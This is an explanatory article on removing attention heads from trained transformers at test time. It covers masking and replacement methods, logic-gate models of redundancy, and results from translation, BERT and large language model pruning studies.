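# Removing attention heads at test time: what it shows about redundancy and localisation in neural networks

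## Removing an attention head and reading the result

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence or the objects in a picture. Most current language models are transformers. Their attention layers pass information from one position in the sequence to another, and each of these layers contains several small units, called attention heads, that work in parallel. Head removal means cancelling the contribution of one or more heads in a trained network and then measuring how well the network does its task without them. Papers also call this ablation, masking, knockout or test-time pruning.

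Researchers remove attention heads to find out how a network organises a computation. A network that names an object's colour might rely on three heads or three hundred, and its answers would look the same either way. Plots of where the heads attend give hints but can mislead. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies in which very different attention patterns produced identical predictions. Removing a head is an experiment on the network itself, so a change in performance is evidence of cause. The strength of that evidence depends on what replaces the head, which other heads are removed at the same time, and what the experimenter compares the result with.

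### What a head computes

Take a picture of a red mug, a green bowl and a blue book, with the question "What colour is the mug?" The network represents every word and every object as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. An attention head multiplies these vectors by matrices learned in training and so obtains three further kinds of vector. The word "mug" yields a query. Each object yields a key, which the head compares with the query, and a value, which holds the content that the head can pass on. For the sake of the example, let each value hold the colour of its object. (Real value vectors seldom have so clean a meaning.)

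The comparison is a dot product, which is large when query and key point in similar directions. Dividing it by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, gives each object a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head returns the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad r = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

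Here $q$ is the query, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of object $j$, $\alpha_j$ is its weight, and $r$ is the head's result. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer.

Suppose the scores are 2 for the mug, 1 for the bowl, which somewhat resembles a mug, and 0 for the book. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by the total, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the head returns a blend of 67 per cent red, 24 per cent green and 9 per cent blue. Saying that a head "attends to" the mug means only that the mug has a large weight in this sum.

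In the example, the query comes from the question and the keys and values come from the picture, which is called cross-attention. When all three come from the same sequence, the layer performs self-attention. Head removal works the same way for both.

### A layer as a sum of heads

The original transformer ran eight heads in each attention layer. Every head had its own matrices and returned a vector of 64 entries. The layer joined the eight results end to end into one vector of 512 entries and multiplied it by a further matrix, the output projection. Written like this, the heads look entangled, because the projection mixes all 512 entries. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that the same calculation splits into separate parts. Cut the output projection $W^O$ into one block of rows per head, and the layer's output is a plain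 sum:

$$\text{Concat}(r_1, \dots, r_H)\,W^O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h W^O_h$$

Each head multiplies its result by its own block and adds the product to the total. To remove heads, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a mask variable in front of each term:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h\, r_h W^O_h, \qquad \xi_h \in \{0, 1\}$$

When every $\xi_h$ is 1, the network runs as trained. Setting one $\xi_h$ to 0 removes that head's term without changing the learned weights. The mask has to act before the projection adds the heads together, and Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that gets this wrong.

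The layer's sum is then added to what Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream, a running total, kept for each position, of the original input vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Later layers take their input from this total, so deleting a head's term both removes it from the final sum and changes the input to every later component. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes removal from a milder procedure that rescales a head's direct contribution to the output scores without changing the residual stream. The drop in performance measured after removal combines both effects with any adjustment that later layers make.

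### What takes the head's place

The mask above puts zeros where the head's result used to be, but zero is only one possible choice. In general an experimenter replaces $r_h$ with some other vector $a_h$:

$$r_h \;\rightarrow\; \xi_h\, r_h + (1 - \xi_h)\, a_h$$

Zero ablation sets $a_h = 0$. Mean ablation sets $a_h$ to the head's average result over a collection of inputs. Resample ablation sets $a_h$ to the head's result on another input drawn at random from the same collection. In the scene with the mug, the head passes on no colour under zero ablation and always passes on the same average blend under mean ablation. Under resample ablation, it might pass on "yellow" from a picture of a yellow mug.

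*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average, which makes the difference between zero and mean ablation clear. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes only the variation, which is the only part that could carry information about the input image. If later layers have come to depend on the average, as they might on a fixed offset, zero ablation does damage that has little to do with lost information. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled because an activation of zero has no special meaning inside a network.

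A more selective variant takes the replacement activations from an input the experimenter chooses. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest inserting activations from "The Louvre is in". Only the landmark changes, so replacing the activations of a head that deals with grammar should have no effect. For the mug, one could use activations from the same picture with the mug painted blue. However, the result concerns only the difference between the two inputs.

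In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) look for the constant replacement that minimises the network's loss, its numerical measure of error. They start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a smaller loss on average, so any extra damage under zero, mean or resample ablation comes from the replacement value, not the missing information. This extra damage can make up most of the measured effect.

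Uniform attention keeps the head active but gives every position the same weight, $\alpha_j = 1/n$ for $n$ positions. In the example, the head would return equal parts of red, green and blue, so its output would still show which colours are in the picture but not which one belongs to the mug. In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) used this replacement on a network that answers questions about images, and called it pruning. They had noticed that many of the heads processing visual input already spread their attention almost evenly. For such a head, uniform attention changes almost nothing, whereas zero ablation would still delete its output. So even if uniform attention in a head doesn't hurt a network's performance, the network may still depend on that head's output.

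### Probing a network and making it smaller

"Pruning" can also refer to work with a different purpose. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads of an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 BLEU, a standard score for the overlap between a machine translation and a human one. They attached a gate to each head and used training to determine which gates to close. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), which adopts the method, contrasts these trainable gates with the fixed 0-or-1 gates of an ablation. When the rest of the network can train along with the gates, the remaining heads can learn to do what the removed heads did. The result then shows that a network with ten encoder heads can translate almost as well, but not how many heads the original network was using.

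Learning which heads to remove does not have to involve retraining. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) all of the model's weights stay frozen and only the gates learn. Training looks for the gate settings that make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\max(0,\ \Delta - m) + \lambda\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the rise in the model's loss caused by the gates, $m$ is the tolerated rise, and $g_i$, between 0 and 1, is how far open the gate of head $i$ is. The researchers set $m$ to zero, so the first term penalises any increase in loss. The second term penalises open gates, with a strength set by the constant $\lambda$. After 1,000 training steps, each gate becomes fully open or fully closed, and the closed heads output zeros. Although a search chooses which heads to remove, their removal still serves as a probe because the remaining heads have had no chance to adapt.

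Masking a head saves no time, because the head still does its whole calculation before the mask multiplies the result by zero. To make the network faster, the head must be physically removed. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) scores the heads with reversible masks, then rebuilds the attention layers without the matrix rows and columns of the unwanted heads. Michel and colleagues measured the gain in speed for BERT, a language model with 144 heads. With half of the heads physically removed, BERT processed 17.5 per cent more examples per second when it handled 16 or 64 at once, but only 1.9 per cent more when it handled them one at a time. An engineer can discard a head if the smaller network performs well enough, but that performance is little evidence of what the head did.

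### Random removal and selective retention

The simplest design is to remove one head at a time. Two other designs give more direct evidence about whether a computation involves many heads or few. In random removal, the experimenter removes a random set of heads, measures performance, and repeats this with many random sets. In selective retention, the experimenter removes all heads except those that meet a criterion, such as attending to the object the question is about.

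Researchers describe the results with five terms, which they do not always distinguish. A set of heads is *necessary* if removing it destroys performance, and *sufficient* if removing all the other heads preserves performance. A head is *redundant*, given the heads that remain, if removing it does not reduce performance. A function is *localised* if a few heads perform it and removing them destroys it, and *distributed* if many heads each perform a small part.

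If performance holds up when a large share of the heads is removed at random, researchers usually conclude that the function is redundant or distributed. If the function is localised, removing small random sets of heads should give uneven results, since most sets miss the critical heads but an occasional one includes them. If performance survives when only the heads chosen by a rule are kept, those heads are sufficient, and researchers tend to call the function localised. Failure is harder to interpret, because the other heads may supply something essential or the rule may have picked the wrong ones. Success should also be compared with the result of keeping an equal number of randomly chosen heads, since it is not due to the rule if they do just as well.

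Such a comparison set, with the same number of heads and often drawn from the same layers, is called a matched control. It is equally important when the experimenter removes the chosen heads and keeps the rest. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a model that answers questions about fine details in images. The researchers selected heads using 96 questions from outside the evaluation sets, without looking at accuracy. For each of 128 heads, they compared the share of visual attention inside the box containing the evidence with the share in control boxes of equal size. The model answered 74.1 per cent of the test questions correctly when intact, 73.5 per cent without four random heads, and 60.3 per cent without the four highest-scoring heads. Those four clearly contribute far more than an arbitrary four, but they are not strictly necessary, because the model still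 answers about three in five questions correctly without them. A retention test would be needed to show whether they are sufficient.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sharper contrast. Removing five selected heads from the language model Llama-3.1-8B lowered its performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 41 per cent, and on arithmetic by about 60 per cent. Performance on general tasks fell by 1 per cent. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by 6 per cent, with a standard deviation nearly as large. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with their means instead of zeros still lowered performance by 36 per cent, so most of the effect does not depend on setting the outputs to zero.

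Removing low-scoring heads is a weaker control than removing randomly chosen ones. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) ranks heads by their causal effect on a task and compares removing the top-ranked heads with removing heads whose scores are near zero. Removing the top heads does more damage, and performance declines only slightly even when a large fraction of the low-scoring heads is removed. The paper concludes that a small subset of heads holds the relevant information. The comparison confirms that the ranking is informative, but the low-scoring heads were selected for having little effect on the task, so removing them was already expected to do the least harm.

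In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) summarise earlier work on language models as showing that, for a given task, many heads can be removed with little loss of performance and a small set is critical. They report that removing certain small sets of heads improves performance on a task without further training. They also prove, in a simplified model, that training on two tasks with conflicting features can concentrate the conflict in particular heads, so that removing those heads helps one task and harms the other. An unchanged score after removal may therefore also be the net result of a gain and a loss.

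### Two heads, A and B

Suppose that two heads, A and B, both pass on the colour of the mug, and that either is enough to answer the question. The network can still answer after losing one head, but removing both reduces it to chance. Now suppose that the question is "Are the mug and the book the same colour?", and that A passes on the colour of the mug and B that of the book. Answering requires both colours, so removing either head makes the network fail.

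Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, borrow the names of logic gates for these arrangements. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, and an AND gate needs both. They add the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes a share of the output. They built all three in a tiny transformer with one layer and two heads. Each head outputs a constant, and the result is a simple function of their sum $x$. In the OR and AND gates, both heads output 1. The OR gate computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ and the AND gate computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The ADDER gate computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$, with head A outputting 1 and head B outputting 1.5.

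| Heads in place | Either suffices (OR) | Both needed (AND) | Shares add up (ADDER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR column, removing either A or B alone changes nothing. An experimenter who tests heads one at a time would therefore rank both equal to a third head, C, that plays no part in the task. Removing all three on the basis of that ranking would destroy the function. All three are redundant in the defined sense, because each can be removed if the others remain, but only C is useless. Michel and colleagues include this condition in their finding, describing a head whose removal makes no difference as redundant "given the rest of the model".

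Removing heads one at a time, and restoring only those whose removal does harm, gives a different wrong answer when either of two heads, A and B, is enough for the task. Removing A first has no effect, but B then becomes essential, so the search identifies B as the only head that matters. If the search starts with B, it identifies A instead. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) used a two-head OR gate to show that none of the three search methods it examined recovered both inputs. One of them, which estimates importance from gradients while everything else stays in place, found neither.

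Retention does better on this pair. The output is 1 with A or B alone and 0 with C alone, so the test separates the duplicates from the idle head. It does worse on the AND gate, where both heads look useless because neither produces a 1 alone. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same trade-off for activation patching. Replacing single activations with corrupted ones finds every part of an AND gate but misses the inputs of an OR gate, and restoring single activations in a corrupted run does the reverse. This is because each head in an OR gate is sufficient but not necessary, and the opposite is true in an AND gate.

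The ADDER column is the smallest possible case of a distributed function, which differs from a redundant one. If ten heads each hold a complete copy of the answer, removing five loses nothing. If they each hold a tenth of the evidence instead, removing five loses half of it, but removing one loses only 10 per cent, which noise in a small test set can easily hide. Papers often treat "distributed" and "redundant" as interchangeable because both arrangements survive modest random removal. A measure that registers partial losses can tell them apart when it is repeated at several levels of removal.

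An all-or-nothing measure may make the same two heads look redundant or not, depending on its threshold. Suppose the network in the ADDER column answers correctly whenever the sum of the heads' contributions exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, either head is enough, and the pair behaves like an OR gate. At 2, both are needed. At 1.2, the network survives the loss of A, since B still supplies 1.5, but fails without B, so the function appears to be located in B alone. Only the amount of evidence needed for a correct answer differs between the three cases. Harder questions could therefore make a function look less redundant than easy ones do, even if the network computes it in the same way.

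Chen and colleagues looked for the three gates in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads, using sentences in which the model must supply the correct one of two names. They sorted the connections between components into gate types and then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, but considerably less for ADDER gates. Removing a single connection from an OR gate had little effect, though this partly follows from the sorting method, which put connections in the OR group when tests that corrupt the model's activations had failed to pick them out. Stronger evidence is that OR gates almost always joined components that earlier work had assigned the same function, as expected of duplicates, while AND gates joined components with different functions.

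Removing heads in combination can reveal redundancy that single removals miss, but testing every combination soon takes too much compute. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. If four heads each performed the same function, none of these removals would disable it. Random removal tests only a sample of the possible combinations, but it can remove dozens of heads at once.

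## Removing heads one by one from translation and language models

In 2019, Michel and colleagues ran the experiments that made head removal a common method. They removed heads from two trained networks in three ways: one at a time, all but one within a single layer, and in growing numbers across the whole network. The three results differed greatly, and later writers have sometimes confused them.

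One of the networks is the large version of the original transformer, trained to translate English into French on data from WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. Its encoder processes the English sentence with six layers of self-attention. Its decoder, which produces the French sentence, has six layers of self-attention over the words produced so far and six layers of cross-attention to the encoder's output. Each of these 18 layers has 16 heads, for a total of 288. The network scored 36.05 BLEU with all its heads intact. The other network is BERT, which has 12 heads in each of 12 layers. It was trained further on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to classify whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Michel and colleagues removed heads by replacing their outputs with zeros and did no training afterwards.

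### One head at a time

Only eight of the 96 heads in the translation encoder changed the BLEU score significantly (p < 0.01) when removed individually, and removing four of those eight raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 BLEU and the largest gain was 0.24. Most single-head removals also made little difference to BERT's accuracy. Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant at test time.

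The other 88 encoder heads may still contribute to translation. No change smaller than 0.15 BLEU reached significance, so a head that contributes 0.1 BLEU would look the same as one that contributes nothing. A head whose function is duplicated elsewhere in the model would also look the same, like A and B in the OR gate.

Michel and colleagues repeated the test on Reddit comments for the translation network and, for BERT, on sentence pairs from genres absent from its training data. In both networks, removing a head had correlated effects on the original and new test sets, with a coefficient above 0.5. The heads with the largest effects also tended to be the same on both sets. Michel and colleagues suggest that these heads are "universally" important, which is a strong word given that each network performed the same task on both test sets.

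### One head per layer

In the second experiment, Michel and colleagues kept only one head in a layer and left the other layers intact. They tried each head in turn and reported the best score. This inflates the score, because they used the same sentences to pick the head and to score it. In an appendix, they therefore picked the head on one test set and measured the drop in performance on another. The table gives the change in BLEU for the translation network, first with one test set for both purposes and then with separate ones.

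| Layer | Encoder self-attention | Cross-attention | Decoder self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.31 / −1.96 | +0.24 / +0.02 | −0.03 / +0.03 |
| 2 | −0.16 / −0.57 | +0.06 / +0.09 | +0.12 / −0.13 |
| 3 | +0.12 / −0.45 | +0.05 / −0.42 | +0.18 / 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.15 / −0.30 | −0.24 / −0.60 | +0.17 / −0.31 |
| 5 | +0.02 / −0.32 | −1.55 / −2.75 | −0.04 / −0.66 |
| 6 | −0.36 / −0.67 | −13.56 / −18.89 | +0.24 / −0.03 |

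Reducing a layer to its best head usually lowers the score little, but doing so in the last cross-attention layer lowers it by 13.56 BLEU, more than a third of the network's score. The decoder receives the English sentence only through cross-attention, and one head in the last of these layers is clearly not enough, even though the five layers before it keep all their heads. With separate test sets, the loss is significant for half of the 18 layers, though it is less than one point for all but three. BERT is less affected. None of its 12 layers shows a significant loss in either version, and the largest loss is 0.96 percentage points of accuracy.

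In the first encoder layer, removing 15 of the 16 heads together did more damage than the sum of their single removals. The paper's single-removal losses for any 15 heads add up to at most 0.51 BLEU, but removing 15 together lowered BLEU by at least 1.31, whichever head stayed. Either some of these heads compensate when others are removed, or small losses grow when they occur together.

### Removal across all layers

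The same problem arises between layers. Even if a network can do with one head in any single layer, it may not be able to do with one head in every layer. Cutting one layer down to a single head removes only 15 of the translation network's 288 heads (about 5 per cent), or 11 of BERT's 144 (about 8 per cent). The heads in the other layers remain and may compensate for the missing ones. Later work on backup heads found that some heads even change their output when another head is missing. Cutting every layer at once removes this compensation between layers, and each later layer also receives an input already distorted by the earlier cuts.

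For the third experiment, Michel and colleagues needed an order in which to remove heads from the whole network, because testing every combination was impractical. Ideally, they would have measured how much the loss changes when each head goes, which takes a separate pass through the data for every head. They estimated the change from its slope instead. If the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changed along a straight line as the mask variable $\xi_h$ went from 1 to 0, the slope at $\xi_h = 1$ would give the whole difference:

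$$\mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 1) - \mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 0) \approx \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right|_{\xi_h = 1}$$

The importance score is the average size of this slope over the inputs $x$:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|o_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial o_h(x)}\right|$$

Here $o_h(x)$ is the head's contribution to the output of its layer. The second form follows from the chain rule, since the mask multiplies $o_h$. One forward and one backward pass through the data give the scores of all heads. Without the absolute value, a head that lowers the loss on some inputs and raises it on others could score zero.

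Michel and colleagues computed the scores on data outside the test set, rescaled them within each layer, and removed 10 per cent of the heads at a time, starting with the lowest scores. The translation network could lose up to 20 per cent of its heads and BERT up to 40 per cent without noticeable harm. Beyond these points, performance fell sharply. Ordering the heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone gave worse results than ordering them by $I_h$, perhaps because most of those effects were too small to measure reliably.

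Like single removals, the score can miss heads that back each other up. If two heads form an OR gate, the output stays at 1 when either head's contribution shrinks slightly, so both have a slope of zero and are among the first removed. A network with many such pairs would tolerate removals until it lost the second head of a pair, then fail quickly. These two networks behaved much like that, but the experiment does not establish that such pairs were the reason, since accumulated small losses could also produce a sharp fall.

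In the paper's experiments, 40 per cent of BERT's heads could be removed with minimal loss of performance on MultiNLI, about 50 per cent on judging grammaticality and recognising paraphrases, and up to 60 per cent on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Kadem and Zheng credit the paper with showing that 70 to 90 per cent can be removed with so little loss, which none of its experiments found. The higher figure may come from the per-layer experiment, which removed 11 of one layer's 12 heads (92 per cent) and left the other layers whole. In a later summary, Michel and colleagues give a qualified yes to the question in the paper's title, saying that multiple heads are in general better than one.

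How many heads the translation network could lose also depended on the kind of attention. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from one kind at a time, translation quality collapsed once they had removed more than 60 per cent of the cross-attention heads, but the network still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20 per cent of the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention heads left.

### When the differences between heads appear

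Michel and colleagues also tested a smaller German–English network, with 6 layers and 8 heads per layer, during training. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they removed growing shares of heads in order of $I_h$. In the first two epochs, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that the heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch onwards, they could remove up to 40 per cent of the heads while the network kept 85 to 90 per cent of its score. They report that the split between useful and dispensable heads began to appear as early as the third epoch.

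Redundancy therefore seems to develop during training. The straight-line decline in the first two epochs is consistent with a distributed function, but also with $I_h$ being uninformative in a barely trained network, in which case removing heads in order of score would amount to removing them in random order. The paper does not include a comparison with random removal, which would help to separate these explanations.

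### Head roles and learned gates

In the same year, Voita and colleagues began by asking what the heads do. They studied translation from English into Russian, German and French, using encoders with 48 heads. To find the heads that matter, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network and assigns each component a share of it. In every layer, a few heads received far larger shares than the rest, and these heads had three recognisable roles.

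Voita and colleagues counted a head as positional if its largest weight fell on the same neighbour, either the previous or the next word, at least 90 per cent of the time. They counted a head as syntactic if it connected words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, at least 10 per cent more accurately than a rule that always picks the word at the relation's most common distance. In an English–Russian network trained on subtitles, the best head for finding an object's verb was right 84 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for the rule. The third role belonged to one head in the first layer, which attended most to the rarest word in the sentence. On subtitles it did so in 66 per cent of cases, leaving aside sentences made up entirely of very common words.

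To see whether the remaining heads were needed, Voita and colleagues used the trainable gates mentioned earlier, one gate $g_i$ per head. The number of open gates changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. They made each gate random during training, with adjustable probabilities of being exactly 0 or exactly 1, and added the expected number of open gates to the translation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0)\bigr)$$

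A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Training started from the already trained network and continued to update the encoder's weights, while the decoder's stayed fixed. On subtitles, removing 44 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU by 0.25. The heads with recognisable roles were removed last, and all the roles were still present when 17 encoder heads remained.

Heads that keep training during pruning can take over the work of those removed. Voita and colleagues found that as the number of heads fell, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. Keeping the decoder fixed prevented functions from moving into it, but they could still move within the encoder. The survival of a role is good evidence that the role is useful for translation, but weaker evidence about which head performed it before pruning.

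A comparison with Michel and colleagues suggests how much the extra training matters. Their translation network fell from 36 to around 30 BLEU when it kept 20 per cent of its encoder heads. Voita and colleagues' English–Russian network kept almost the same share, 10 of 48, and lost 0.15 BLEU. The networks also differ in size, language and how the researchers chose the heads, so training may not explain the whole gap.

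Despite their different methods, the two papers agree that cross-attention is the most resistant to pruning. When Voita and colleagues put gates on all three kinds of attention, encoder self-attention lost heads first. The pruned networks also did better than networks trained from a random start with the same few heads. With 26 of 144 heads left, the pruned network scored 28.90 BLEU, against 28.41 for the one trained from scratch and 29.6 for the full network. Heads that a trained network can do without may therefore have been useful during training.

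### Larger language models

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, applied $I_h$ to OPT-66B, a language model much larger than BERT, with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They removed the lowest-ranked heads first, 10 per cent at a time and without retraining. Average accuracy over 14 tasks hardly changed until about 70 per cent of the heads were gone.

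The effect of removing heads varied between tasks, which the average does not show. On two tasks, accuracy without worked examples in the prompt was higher with 70 per cent of the heads removed than with all of them in place. On another, accuracy was low from the start, so it could not fall much. Bansal and colleagues also removed heads for one task using the importance ranking computed for another. With the ranking from a reading comprehension task, accuracy on two common-sense reasoning tasks barely changed up to 50 per cent removal, but fell sharply by 70 per cent. Which heads can be removed therefore depends on the task, especially in the middle of the ranking. They also measured how well each head copies earlier words. The model's total capacity for copying declined steadily as the least important heads were removed, so even low-ranked heads contribute to it.

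$I_h$ is still a standard criterion for removing heads, and the sharp fall in performance still occurs. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, examined the heads that BERT lost during the fall on a sentiment task. Some had low scores but attended strongly to the very words that express the sentiment. The paper also derives an upper bound on the increase in loss:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \;\le\; \sum_{h \text{ removed}} I_h \;+\; \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_{h \text{ removed}} \lVert A_h \rVert^2$$

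$A_h$ is the head's output, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the loss can curve. Ranking by $I_h$ keeps the first sum small but ignores the second. Removing a head with zero slope and a large output, such as either input of an OR gate, can raise the loss entirely through the second sum. Choi and colleagues expect the second sum to be smaller than the first under normal conditions, so the bound alone does not explain the sharp fall. The bound also treats the heads as parallel parts of one layer and leaves out how removing a head changes the input to later layers. Their remedy is to combine $I_h$ with a measure of how concentrated each head's attention is, which improved the pruned models' performance by up to 15.2 per cent.

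Another remedy is to recompute the ranking after every removal. Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, checked that this could matter by removing one head from BERT, which changed the gradients in other layers as well as the head's own. Their score multiplies the sizes of the gradients for a head's query, key and value matrices. With about 20 per cent of its heads left, BERT still classified 90.08 per cent of financial texts correctly, against 96.82 per cent intact. That is far more heads removed than was possible with $I_h$ on MultiNLI, but the task is different and the error rate triples. Removing the highest-scoring heads first made accuracy collapse early, and removing heads at random generally did more harm than removing the lowest-scoring first, so the score does help identify which heads matter. It is less clear whether recomputing the score helps, because the main rival ranking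 was computed once but also used a different score.

In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) masked heads one at a time in two newer language models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and measured the rise in loss on mathematics, common-sense and science problems. Fewer than 20 per cent of the heads had large effects. In Llama, these were mainly in a narrow band of middle layers and at the two ends of the network, while most heads in layers 15 to 27 had effects near zero. When whole heads were removed in order of these effects, language modelling and reasoning both deteriorated sharply once a few important heads were gone, though the paper gives no figures for this comparison. Sheth and colleagues instead used the measured effects to decide which individual weights to delete.

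### Groups of heads and the order of removal

When many heads share a function, removing only the most typical ones may reveal little. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports an example involving induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated passage by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and attending to the word that followed it. The researchers picked the five clearest induction heads in each of several GPT-2 and Pythia language models and replaced their outputs with averages. This destroyed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the gain from repetition. They then removed the larger group containing these heads. In Pythia-2.8B, the group comprises 443 of 1,024 heads, and removing it destroyed 97.1 per cent of the gain, whereas removing the same number of heads from outside it destroyed 2.9 per cent. The function is therefore confined to less than half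 of the model's heads but spread widely among them.

In four of the models, the loss from removing the five heads plus the loss from removing the rest of the group was well above the loss from removing the whole group. An AND gate behaves this way because removing either input disables it, so the sum counts the same loss twice. In the first layer of the translation encoder, the effects of removing heads singly added up to less than the effect of removing them together, as with an OR gate. Adding up the effects of single removals can therefore overstate or understate the importance of a set of heads.

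The results also depend on the order of removal. Removing the lowest-ranked heads first tests how many a network can do without, while removing the highest-ranked first tests how few must be removed to break a function. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the components that produced it. In models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, zeroing a few heads from either end of the ranking could increase the number of correct predictions, but performance collapsed as more were zeroed, in most of the reported cases after 200 to 400 heads. Zeroing random heads, or heads with SHAP values near zero, led to a gradual decline.

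Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on continuing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. They scrambled the pattern in a prompt, inserted a head's output from intact prompts, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They then removed heads, starting with the highest-ranked. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, removing the top 125 lowered accuracy from 71.5 per cent to below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. After 800 removals, accuracy was zero. Since guessing would score higher, the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers, so the results of the later removals reveal little about patterns in particular.

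Pinier and colleagues also removed 800 heads that look like obvious candidates for solving the task, because their attention favours the item that occurs only once, which is the answer in AAABAAA. Accuracy fell only to 63.5 per cent, whereas removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50 per cent. A random set of 800 contains about 20 of the 125 top-ranked heads on average, and the set chosen by attention may well contain fewer.

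## Removing heads at random

In most of the experiments so far, a ranking determined which heads to remove. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, chose the heads at random. They could remove three quarters of the heads from their translation networks and lose less than one BLEU point. However, they trained the networks further after removing the heads, so the result partly reflects what the remaining heads learned during that training.

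### Random pruning followed by training

Budhraja and colleagues removed randomly chosen heads from two kinds of network, each with 144 heads. One was the base version of the original transformer, with 8 heads in each of 18 attention layers, trained to translate English into Russian or German. The other was BERT, which they tested on four tasks, including judging whether one sentence implies another and whether a film review is positive. They set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero, then trained the translation networks for 30 epochs and BERT for 10. They averaged each score over three random draws, and the standard deviation was below 1 per cent of the average.

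| Heads removed | English–Russian BLEU | English–German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.09 | 27.95 |
| 25% | 29.59 | 28.19 |
| 50% | 29.38 | 28.02 |
| 60% | 28.94 | 27.88 |
| 75% | 28.22 | 27.49 |
| 87% | 27.47 | 26.92 |

Removing 87 per cent of the heads leaves only one in each layer. BERT's average accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with half of its heads removed and by 7 points with 90 per cent removed. The translation networks' small gains with 25 and 50 per cent of heads removed may come from the extra training, since the paper doesn't say whether the intact networks also received it.

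Voita and colleagues found that heads in the lower layers of self-attention and the upper layers of cross-attention matter most. To test whether these heads are harder to prune, Budhraja and colleagues compared networks that kept most of their heads in those layers with networks that kept most of them elsewhere. At five removal rates between 25 and 75 per cent, the two versions never differed by more than 0.4 BLEU, and at two of those rates the version that kept most of its heads elsewhere did better.

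They also varied which kind of attention lost the most heads. In their published scores, taking the most from decoder self-attention was best at three of the four removal rates, and taking the most from the encoder was never best, although they reported that each of the three options was best at least once. Most of the differences are small, but with 82 per cent of the heads removed, the network scored 27.83 BLEU when decoder self-attention had lost the most and 26.95 when cross-attention had. This fits the earlier evidence that cross-attention is the hardest kind to do without.

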